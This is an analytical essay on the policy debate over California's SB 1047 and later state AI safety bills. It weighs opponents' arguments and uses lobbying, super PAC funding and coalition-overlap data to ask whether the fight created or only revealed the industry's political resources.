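In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold exempted start-ups. Wiener added that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary liability law. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and by Wiener's account only if a covered developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

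a16z answered that AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, that the bill also applied to people who modified a covered model, and that the compute used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of models covered by the bill would at least triple within a year.

That count is mistaken because a16z applied the bill's threshold for fine-tuning an already covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations, to whole training runs. The threshold for training runs was 10^26, which, according to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached. The argument about the growth rate is better. At 4.1-fold a year, training runs would grow from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months, so the compute threshold would soon have excluded much less. But as computing gets cheaper, the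 same training run costs less, so a start-up would fall further below the $100 million cost threshold. A company would cross that threshold only by spending more, and one that spends $100 million on a single model is not a small start-up. a16z had a stronger case on modifications, and the final bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning addressed part of it.

Some opponents think the exemption makes things worse. A letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats, warned that if only a few major firms have to comply, those firms can influence the regulator to protect their power. McCune similarly argued in a16z's 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* that if the ten biggest labs write the safety benchmarks and a regulator approves them, the labs can write tests that a young company can't pass.

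This worry had some basis in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI and people in government and industry discussed licenses for frontier models. It fits SB 1047 less well. The post on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill, although it was supposedly designed to protect them.

California tried to avoid this issue in its next bill, SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments limited the bill's definition of a "large developer" to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue that also meet the compute threshold. Researchers can now check how many companies meet both tests, how much they spend on compliance, and whether new companies still enter the market.

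### Responsibility for models that anyone can alter

The objection from open-source developers is harder to answer with a threshold. In a letter opposing New York's RAISE Act, the AI Alliance (2025), whose backers include Meta and IBM, argued that once a company publishes a model's weights, other people decide how to alter and use it. A law that makes the original developer assess and reduce the risks of those uses therefore requires it to predict what strangers will do. The Alliance argued that a cautious company would stop publishing its largest models or forbid New Yorkers to use them, and predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. Start-ups would lose free access to advanced models and have to pay for an alternative or use a worse one.

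Academics made much the same case against SB 1047. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, along with junior researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement that CalChamber (2024) publicized. They feared the bill would discourage open releases and called its public benefits "hypothetical". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, posted a coalition letter that called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. The signers added that this could hurt safety, because safety researchers rely on open models for much of their work.

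Supporters' best reply is about the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which many people thought would prevent anyone from releasing one openly. Wiener said the requirement was never meant to cover copies outside the developer's possession, and he amended the bill to make that explicit. SB 53 replaced the mandate with a requirement that developers disclose whether they can shut down a model under their control.

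These changes dealt with shutdown better than with liability. Under SB 1047, a developer still had to take reasonable care before releasing a model. If outsiders can easily remove a model's safeguards, reasonable care might sometimes mean not publishing it. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, accepted something close to this. Kohler reports his view that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm, which terms of service forbidding illegal activity won't fix. Bengio and the Alliance agree that nobody can recall a published model, but Bengio concludes that developers should check a model before release, while the Alliance concludes that they shouldn't be blamed afterward.

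Others in the open-source world objected mostly to the drafting. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Jernite said the aim of making developers more accountable was in line with the company's positions, but the bill overlooked models built by public bodies, philanthropies and groups of researchers.

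The AI Alliance's prediction about New York is easy to test in principle, because developers of large open models will either withdraw them from the state or keep offering them. The Alliance and a16z both object to compute thresholds, but their reasons are harder to combine. The Alliance argued that a threshold misses risk because small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones, while a16z feared that it would catch too many models. Compute could be a bad measure in both ways, but fixing one fault tends to worsen the other.

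### Fifty states, fifty sets of rules

People in every state use the same models, so a state that regulates how developers build them is in effect regulating for the whole country. Opponents say that fifty states doing this separately would create conflicting duties that only large companies could track. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cited a Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, in his congressional testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Polis had asked Congress to override state AI laws, including Colorado's own, and warned that a patchwork could hold back innovation and competition.

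Opponents also make a constitutional argument. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have read this as barring states from burdening that commerce far beyond the local benefit. a16z argued that SB 1047 failed this test because its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California close to nil. This argument is only partly separate from the policy debate, because a judge would have to weigh the same disputed facts about risk and cost that the legislature did.

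Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) answers the practical complaint by pointing out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs are all subject to state rules, and that those rules have protected consumers. Kohler reports that Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that replaced SB 1047. On that view, states should act until Congress does, whereas most opponents want states to stop before Congress acts or when it does.

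Counts of bills exaggerate the size of the patchwork. McCune wrote in 2025 that the states and Congress had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and by 2026 spoke of thousands, while acknowledging that many would not pass. Many also have nothing to do with frontier developers. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank that wants one federal framework, listed a New York restriction on replacing government workers with AI, a South Carolina rule on data about minors, and a Vermont requirement to label AI videos of political candidates, none of which governs how a company trains a model.

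It also matters whether state laws conflict or only overlap. If California and New York ask for similar safety plans, a developer can write one and file it twice. If one state requires what another forbids, the developer can't sell the same product in both. Comparing the duties in enacted state laws would show which situation is more common.

A single federal government can be unpredictable too. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, calls for a consistent national approach in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*. Its leading example of inconsistency is the Trump administration's export-control directives of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take two new models offline within days of their release.

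### The race with China

The argument about China gives all the others more weight. A legislator might accept a safety rule that merely costs some companies money for the sake of caution, but may not accept one that causes the United States to lose its lead in a technology with military uses.

In 2024, a16z told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this made it the worst time to add burdens. McCune later compared AI to nuclear power on a16z's podcast, saying that the United States had built two or three new nuclear plants in the fifty years since it created the agencies that regulate them, a result nobody had intended. McCune said a similar regime for AI would mean that "we lose to China". Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *AI influence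 network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that its leaders were still making the argument the following April.

A newer version of the argument links the defense of open models to competition with China. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argued that countries will compete to supply the platform that everyone else builds on, and that start-ups and researchers around the world will choose open models because they are cheap and easy to modify. Publishing a model's weights also gives them to Chinese developers, but on the podcast McCune agreed with the interviewer that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had already shown that China could develop such models without American help.

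Wiener replied that the rule would cause little delay. The large labs had already promised the White House they would test their models for safety, and SB 1047 made that promise binding. The bill required no license or permission to train or release a model, so nuclear power is a poor comparison. In Wiener's reading, a lab also couldn't escape the bill by leaving California, because it covered any developer that did business there. The firm disputed that reading, and noted that Apple and Meta had withheld AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This is decent evidence that rules can keep some products out of a region, but little evidence on whether they slow the labs down.

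The argument works only if the rule delays American developers enough to matter, China faces no similar delay, and losing the lead would be worse than the accidents or attacks the rule might prevent. Evidence could settle how long the delay would be. Two weeks of testing would matter little to a country six months ahead but a lot to one three weeks ahead. Whether losing the lead is worse than a catastrophe is mostly a value judgment, and people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it.

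### Which rules the opponents would accept

McCune said on the podcast that the firm had not argued for "zero regulation" anywhere in its portfolio. The best evidence for this is a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The firm gave it to lawmakers a week after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside. The roadmap would require protections for minors, and it suggests a federal office to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. Congress would regulate development, and the states would punish harmful use.

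The roadmap also proposes a limited national transparency standard. Developers would disclose a model's builder, release date, intended uses, supported languages and terms of use, and the period its training data covers. The list does not include safety plans, incident reports or outside audits, and California's SB 53 already requires the first two. A company could therefore support a national rule in good faith and still end up with fewer safety duties than it has in California today.

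Fewer people want no new rules at all. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as favoring a "no regulation approach". Yet by 2026 the White House had published recommendations for a federal law, which McCune summarized as covering children, communities, copyright and censorship. That list leaves out frontier safety. Among the academic critics, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google Brain, called SB 1047 the wrong proposal but told Goldman he would welcome a rule against nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

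These differences are easy to miss because nearly everyone in the debate now says they want a federal standard. Comparing what each person's version would still require a frontier developer to do is more informative.

### Who organized first

Many opponents also see themselves as responding to a campaign the other side started. As McCune tells it, the effective altruism movement spent ten years and large sums persuading think tanks and nonprofits to fear AI. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and some give priority to preventing catastrophes, including ones that AI might cause.) When AI executives warned the Senate about AI in 2023, legislators were alarmed, and the movement had proposals ready. Then a handful of large companies negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the White House, and start-ups were left out of the talks. McCune said that a16z's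 policy team was "playing catch up" and that its spending was "dwarfed" by the other side's.

Leading the Future's founders told the same story when they described a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and called their own network "the counterforce". This is close to the backlash explanation, but it comes from the opponents themselves. They have a reason to prefer it, since a company that spends millions on politics looks better if it appears to have started late and in self-defense.

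McCune also borrows a theory about motives from Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder. In the story of "baptists and bootleggers", preachers want to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and smugglers want the ban because it keeps prices high. McCune casts safety advocates as the sincere preachers and established companies that want less competition as the smugglers.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps groups concerned with AI risk, makes the most detailed version of the claim about money. Roytburg reports that Weiss-Blatt found a few donors in the effective altruism movement had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt counts hundreds of groups and calls the result a top-down movement. Sacks went further, arguing that the money had manufactured the public's distrust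 of AI. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The funding is real, and supporters don't deny it. But the $1 billion for studying or reducing a risk includes technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not a lobbying budget. Sacks's inference from the poll is weaker still, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the spending of American philanthropists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize. Californians also seemed to like SB 1047, favoring it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose neutral wording people from both sides had agreed on, according to the post on Astral Codex Ten.

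Whether the safety side still has more money depends on what one counts. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts super PAC spending in the midterms at $44.4 million for AI safety and populist groups, against $27.9 million for the network around Leading the Future. But that network launched with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). These figures don't show who was ahead in 2023, when McCune says the firm was outmatched. A fair comparison for that year would include the safety side's grants for policy work and lobbying and the industry's spending on lobbying, but exclude both sides' laboratory research.

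Supporters of the bill give the opposite account of 2024. According to the post on Astral Codex Ten, the bill's opponents won because some of them had spent decades building political influence. The investor Ron Conway, for example, gave $200,000 and helped rally technology companies when Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, and lobbied against SB 1047 three years later. The two accounts could both be true, because safety groups were working on AI policy before most investors took an interest in it, and some of those investors already knew the governor.

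## Did the fight over SB 1047 give opponents new resources?

SB 1047 is a good test of the two explanations because few people had fought over a frontier AI safety law before it. If bills create their own opponents, the fight should have left those opponents with money, staff and organizations they would otherwise have lacked. They did gain all three over the next two years, but it is much harder to show that the bill caused any of these gains, and some of the most striking figures are among the weakest evidence that it did.

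### From nine opponents to more than a hundred

Wiener first outlined the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, an intent bill, which announces a plan and leaves the detailed rules for later. He introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The early version of SB 1047 was stricter than the one that reached the governor. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), writing before an April 2 hearing, described a bill that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model likely to perform as well, regardless of training cost. Before training began, a developer had to judge whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, then certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' certificates and issue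 safety guidance.

Even so, only nine organizations had registered against the bill, while 41 had registered in favor. All nine were established associations, and none was an AI developer or venture capital firm. One of them, CalChamber, argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, and opposition then grew quickly. A June political newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), described an explosion of online vitriol after the vote. ("Little Tech" is what start-ups and their investors call themselves.) Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees, and Chamber of Progress launched a petition. By August, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta, Google and Microsoft had sent lawmakers long letters. More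 than 130 founders had signed a Y Combinator letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

The official lists of opponents also grew. The California State Assembly's analysis for a June 18 hearing named 19 opponents, including all nine from April, and two more groups that would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Some of the newcomers had no obvious connection to AI, such as trade groups for land title companies, fuel sellers and suppliers of traffic barricades. CalChamber was writing on behalf of a coalition of associations, so joining may have required little more than a signature. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 entities and individuals had taken a position by the final vote, and that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. That implies at least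 113 opponents, more than twelve times the number in April, although the later count includes individuals.

This is roughly what the backlash explanation predicts. The growth came after the bill showed signs of success, and it brought in many people who had little money at stake. But signing takes almost no effort, and even a large group of signers can stop participating once the vote is over.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, told Goldman in July that he had not expected such a massive counteroffensive from the opposition, since his group had tried to focus on requests it considered very reasonable. He later told The Markup that technology companies feared the bill's liability provisions because liability is "alien to tech".

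Others explained the opposition differently. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, partly blamed the first draft, with its perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, thought venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". These explanations differ on whether a gentler bill would have reduced the opposition much.

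### A softer bill and the same opponents

The bill became less strict, which provides a rough test. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22 alone. By June, the bill exempted any newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, even if training used more than 10^26 operations. According to an estimate in the Assembly analysis, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that compute.

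Some changes addressed critics' objections in ways the critics may not have wanted. One provision let a developer escape most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer couldn't test a model without training it and couldn't train it without the certification. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have to assess its models. The committee also required outside audits from 2028. Later amendments moved the date up to 2026, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047*.

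The largest concessions came on August 15. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and the attorney general became the main enforcer. The June text barred releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The new text changed this to "will cause or materially enable", which is harder for a prosecutor to prove.

Anthropic, which had asked for the Division's removal, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Few other critics changed their position. Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed. Four days after the amendments, members of Congress acknowledged the improvements in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

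This favors Hendrycks over Kohler and Klaus because removing the provisions they singled out did not break up the opposition. But the test is imperfect because by August the opponents had been campaigning together for two months, and people who have publicly called a bill a disaster don't easily change their minds over an amendment. A softer bill introduced in February might have met a smaller campaign.

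The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate then approved the amended version 30–9. Only one senator had voted no in May, when the bill was stronger. The campaign may have persuaded some of the nine, but opponents were still far short of a majority.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he rejected opponents' claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in managing risks to national security. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based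 on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and promised to keep working with the legislature.

Astral Codex Ten doubted these reasons, since opponents had mostly feared that the bill would reach small developers, and nobody seemed to be asking for a version that did. The post attributed the veto to political favors instead. Whatever the true reason, both houses had passed the bill, and the opponents won because one official agreed with them or owed them something. They could not count on that happening again, so they had a reason to keep organizing after they won.

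### How much the bill would have cost

The same post tried to measure the bill's cost from share prices. On the day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If investors expected the law to reduce a company's value by 6 percent, its share price should already have been about 2 percent lower, and should have recovered after the veto. The shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index.

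So investors did not share some opponents' prediction that the bill would devastate the AI industry. But the method can't detect a moderate cost. For a company worth $2 trillion, a cost of $200 million is 0.01 percent of its value, which is too small to see in a day's trading but enough reason to hire lobbyists. The method also can't measure the effect on start-ups in a venture capital fund, because their shares don't trade publicly.

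The opponents may have been more worried about similar laws in other states than about SB 1047 itself. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, warned in a June podcast that the bill would "set a precedent for other states". If that was the concern, a campaign that would have been excessive against one law might make sense against fifty. This also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because the precedent would put about as much money at stake whether or not the fight changed anyone.

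### One company's filings before and after

Lobbying disclosures show that Google, which opposed SB 1047, spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter on lobbying in California during the first half of 2024. From July through September, the quarter in which the legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it, Google spent $10.7 million, or 41 times as much. The timing could suggest that SB 1047 prompted the increase, but the totals alone don't establish that.

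Most of the money had nothing to do with SB 1047. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* reported that $9.75 million of it went to two groups that ran advertisements against two bills requiring large platforms to pay for journalism. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, received $7 million, and the California Taxpayers Association received the rest. Excluding those payments changes the comparison considerably.

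| Google's California lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|
| Quarterly average, January to June 2024 | $0.26 million |
| July to September 2024, total | $10.70 million |
| Payments to the two associations | $9.75 million |
| July to September 2024, everything else | $0.95 million |
| Increase that SB 1047 could explain, at most | $0.69 million |

The remaining increase is about 7 percent of the original one. Even $0.69 million is too high an estimate of spending on SB 1047 alone, because Google's filing covered more than 30 bills as well as the governor's office and several agencies. Still, $0.95 million was well above Google's usual quarterly spending, but below its earlier peak of about $1.3 million. California does not require employers of lobbyists to report spending by bill, as CalMatters (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot divide the sum further.

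Any increase in opponents' lobbying may also partly reflect a general rise. CalMatters (2025) found that total spending on lobbying California's government grew by more than 10 percent in 2024, to a record of about $540 million, with oil companies and utilities among the largest spenders.

The filings could also miss part of Google's effort against SB 1047. Wiener said Google's lobbying on his bill was "not a tidal wave" and took place mostly online and on social media. Much of the wider campaign consisted of open letters, podcasts and posts, which cost little and may never appear in a disclosure. Measuring the backlash by lobbying expenditure therefore misses much of it.

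### Lobbying in Washington

Federal filings cover a longer period. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) compared the year before the fight with the year of the fight. The figures for later quarters come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Quartz (2026).

| Federal lobbying | OpenAI (opposed SB 1047) | Anthropic (gave it measured support) |
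|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| January to March 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1.0 million | $1.56 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

The first two rows support the backlash explanation less than they seem to, because OpenAI appears to have built most of its Washington operation before Wiener introduced SB 1047. OpenAI's spending grew almost sevenfold in the year of the bill, while Anthropic's grew less than threefold. But Legis1, which tracks lobbying, dates the start of OpenAI's federal operation to November 2023. If that is right, the $260,000 OpenAI spent in 2023 paid for about two months. At the same pace, a full year would have cost $1.56 million, not much less than OpenAI spent in 2024. Anthropic's starting point is uncertain too, since the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist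 spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts its 2023 total at $210,000.

The quarterly figures support the backlash explanation even less. Axios (2024) found that between the second and third quarters of 2024, when the fight over SB 1047 was most intense, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending fell from $460,000 to $430,000 and a16z's from $660,000 to $450,000, while Anthropic's rose from $150,000 to $220,000. The opponents may have been concentrating on Sacramento that summer, but if the fight was pushing them into politics more generally, their federal spending should probably have risen at least slightly.

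Later, Anthropic, which had supported the amended bill, increased its spending faster than OpenAI, which had opposed it. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled, OpenAI's rose by about 80 percent, and Meta's fell by roughly $900,000, to $7.1 million. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it also took part in the fight and was in a dispute with the White House by 2026. But if spending had grown mainly because companies lost patience with safety bills, Anthropic's should not have grown the fastest.

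Lobbying also grew at companies that SB 1047 would barely have affected. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reported that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD raised their total lobbying budgets that year, while Microsoft, which had written to lawmakers about the bill, spent slightly less than in 2024. Chip makers had other concerns, including limits on exports to China. OpenAI also had federal interests that had little to do with frontier safety, such as copyright and data center construction.

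Staffing figures also suggest that the lobbying buildup started early. The Signal (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's international lobbying team grew from three people in early 2023 to 35 by the summer of 2024, and that the company aimed to reach 50 by the end of that year. The growth began months before even Wiener's intent bill.

OpenAI's hiring of its first lobbyist in Sacramento fits the backlash explanation better. The company made the hire in the spring of 2024, a few months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. OpenAI was also lobbying on a second California bill, about discrimination by AI systems, so SB 1047 doesn't fully explain the hire. Still, OpenAI could use the lobbyist's contacts on the next bill.

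### The founding of Leading the Future

The opponents' largest new resource was Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, eleven months after the veto. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that the network was intended to fight stricter AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC* listed its initial backers as a16z; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and the AI search company Perplexity.

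The $100 million was a pledge. By the end of 2025 the network had raised $50.8 million and had $49.6 million left, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, had each given $12.5 million, so two people supplied about half. That concentration roughly fits Olson's reasoning that the members with the most at stake pay for everyone else.

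Of the super PAC's funders, a16z ran one of the loudest campaigns against SB 1047 in 2024, Brockman's company opposed the bill, and Conway apparently lobbied against it. But The Markup and Pluribus News did not name Lonsdale or Perplexity among the bill's opponents at the time. The overlap also doesn't show whether the fight convinced funders to give to the super PAC or whether they opposed the bill and gave for the same reasons.

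Leading the Future's stated purpose doesn't settle whether the fight over SB 1047 prompted its funding. Its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprinted, described a mission to keep the United States ahead in AI and to serve as the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". The organization wrote that statement for the public, and none of the main donors appears to have published a dated explanation that attributes their gift to SB 1047.

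The timing points at least as strongly to the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck on July 1, 2025, eight weeks before the launch. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) wrote that the donors wanted a single national framework that would override state rules, and that their push followed the Senate's decision. That defeat is a more obvious reason to try to change who sits in Congress than the veto of SB 1047 is. However, the network planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and in August 2025 New York and California had frontier AI bills close to becoming law, including SB 53, Wiener's replacement for SB 1047.

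Other new organizations followed. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, would run issue advertisements promoting federal regulation over state rules. Meta set up its own super PAC in California, and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, had joined the midterm spending by July 2026. The 2024 campaign had relied mostly on existing companies and associations. If the fight over SB 1047 produced the later organizations, it did so after about a year, and much else changed in that time.

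### Fairshake and other possible causes

One of those changes, as the Campaign Legal Center pointed out, was that the donors had a model to copy in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. a16z was one of Fairshake's largest donors in the 2024 election. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future collects large sums from a few donors, backs friendly candidates in both parties and opposes unfriendly ones.

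The crypto industry built its super PAC, Fairshake, independently of the fight over SB 1047. Andreessen and Horowitz already had the money, an interest in keeping regulation light, and recent experience of using elections to get what they wanted. They would plausibly have tried the same method in AI once the federal government or the states got serious about regulating it. Fairshake shows that the donors knew how to build a super PAC, but not whether they would have built one for AI in 2025, at this size, if AI safety bills had not kept coming.

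The 2024 election also changed the incentives. With President Trump's return, the industry had allies in the White House and a realistic hope of overriding state laws. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, which is hard to attribute to a California bill. The companies also had more to protect each year. Kohler and Klaus wrote in October 2024 that the industry was raising hundreds of billions of dollars.

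SB 1047 may also have contributed to the increase. The donors may have learned a method from Fairshake, seen an opportunity in the election, and concluded from SB 1047 that state legislatures were dangerous. If so, no percentage of the $50.8 million can be attributed to the bill alone, because the donors might have given none of it if any one of the three had been missing.

### Telling "created" from "revealed"

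The fight over SB 1047 created a resource if opponents would not have it by now otherwise. If they would have organized anyway and the bill was only their first occasion to do so, the fight revealed the resource instead. No one can observe what would have happened without the bill, but some evidence could still make one answer much more likely.

Dated documents would be the best evidence. An email from autumn 2024 in which a donor proposed a super PAC because of SB 1047 would be strong evidence that the fight created new resources, while a memo from early 2023 with the same plan would be strong evidence against it. An interview given in 2026 would be much weaker evidence.

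If companies that SB 1047 would not have affected began organizing at the same time as those it would have regulated, a shared cause such as the industry's growth becomes more likely. The rise in chip makers' lobbying and Perplexity's support for Leading the Future are weak evidence of such a cause. But it is hard to tell which companies the bill would not have affected. For example, a16z trains no frontier models and would have had no duties as a developer, yet it said the bill threatened the start-ups in which it invests.

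On the evidence so far, the fight over SB 1047 revealed the large companies' lobbying and policy staff more than it created them. They were growing before the bill, and they later grew fastest at a company that had come to support it. There is a stronger case that the fight created new resources among investors and founders. Pluribus News reported that the clash "activated the venture capital industry", and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said the investors had in turn mobilized a network of AI companies. Investors and founders seem to have gained contacts and practice in 2024 more than money.

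Researchers could test whether those contacts lasted by tracking the 130 founders who signed Y Combinator's letter. They could match the signers with otherwise similar Y Combinator founders who didn't sign, leave out anyone who had been politically active before 2024, and count how many in each group later donated to Leading the Future or joined a campaign against another AI bill. A gap between the groups would not prove that the fight caused it, because the signers might have cared more about politics from the start. But if the signers were no more active than the others two years later, it would be hard to argue that the fight had turned them into lasting opponents.

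## Is the opposition one network or a set of temporary alliances?

If the fight over SB 1047 built a lasting coalition, its members should have jointly opposed the next bills, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Fourteen technology associations, business groups and free-market think tanks opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and then at least one of the two later bills. More groups opposed SB 1047 but neither later bill, and the largest AI developers have not acted as a bloc.

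### How to measure a coalition

Researchers usually draw a coalition as a network, in which each organization is a point and a line joins any two that have something in common, such as a letter they both signed, a funder, a board member or a former employee.

Signatures are the easiest evidence to collect, and they are dated. Money is better evidence of commitment, though a funder may pay a group for unrelated reasons. Google, for example, paid the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) $7 million in 2024. The payment ties together two opponents of SB 1047, but it had nothing to do with that bill.

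Tracing shared funders can also lead to guilt by association. Fortune (2024) reported that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of SB 1047 supporters with ties to effective altruism, which included groups funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A network map based on the Campaign Legal Center's total for "Big AI" would be misleading in a similar way, because it would group Anthropic with a16z, although Anthropic has funded Public First, which backs candidates who favor AI regulation.

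Shared staff are harder to trace but can be better evidence of a network. Nathan Leamer, who signed a think-tank letter against SB 1047 in June 2024 as head of the Digital First Project, went on to run Build American AI, the offshoot of Leading the Future. One such move proves little, but dozens would suggest that people were making a career of opposing regulation and carrying contacts and drafts from one fight to the next.

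### Who came back

The overlap between two lists is the number of names on both divided by the number of names on either. It runs from 0, when the lists share nobody, to 1, when they are identical. (Statisticians call it the Jaccard index.)

The official list of opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024 had 21 names, including two groups that were opposed unless amended. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 in September 2025 listed nine, five opposed and four opposed unless amended. All nine were on the earlier list, so the overlap (names on both lists divided by names on either) is 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43.

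Five organizations signed both R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) and its *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025): Chamber of Progress, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Each letter had eight signatories, not counting one person who signed the 2025 letter as an individual.

| Lists compared | On both | On either | Overlap |
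|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 official list (21) and SB 53 official list (9) | 9 | 21 | 0.43 |
| SB 1047 veto letter (8) and RAISE Act letter (8) | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| SB 53 official list (9) and RAISE Act letter (8) | 3 | 14 | 0.21 |
| SB 1047 official list (21) and RAISE Act letter (8) | 4 | 25 | 0.16 |
| SB 1047 official list (21) and SB 1047 veto letter (8) | 2 | 27 | 0.07 |
| For comparison: supporters of SB 1047 (41) and of SB 53 (54) | 11 | 84 | 0.13 |

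The fifth row compares two lists of opponents of the same bill, ten weeks apart, that have almost no names in common. Trade associations with Sacramento lobbyists register opposition with committees, while think tanks and advocacy groups write to governors. The overlap therefore depends at least as much on the kind of list as on how stable the coalition is, and only the first two rows compare lists of the same kind.

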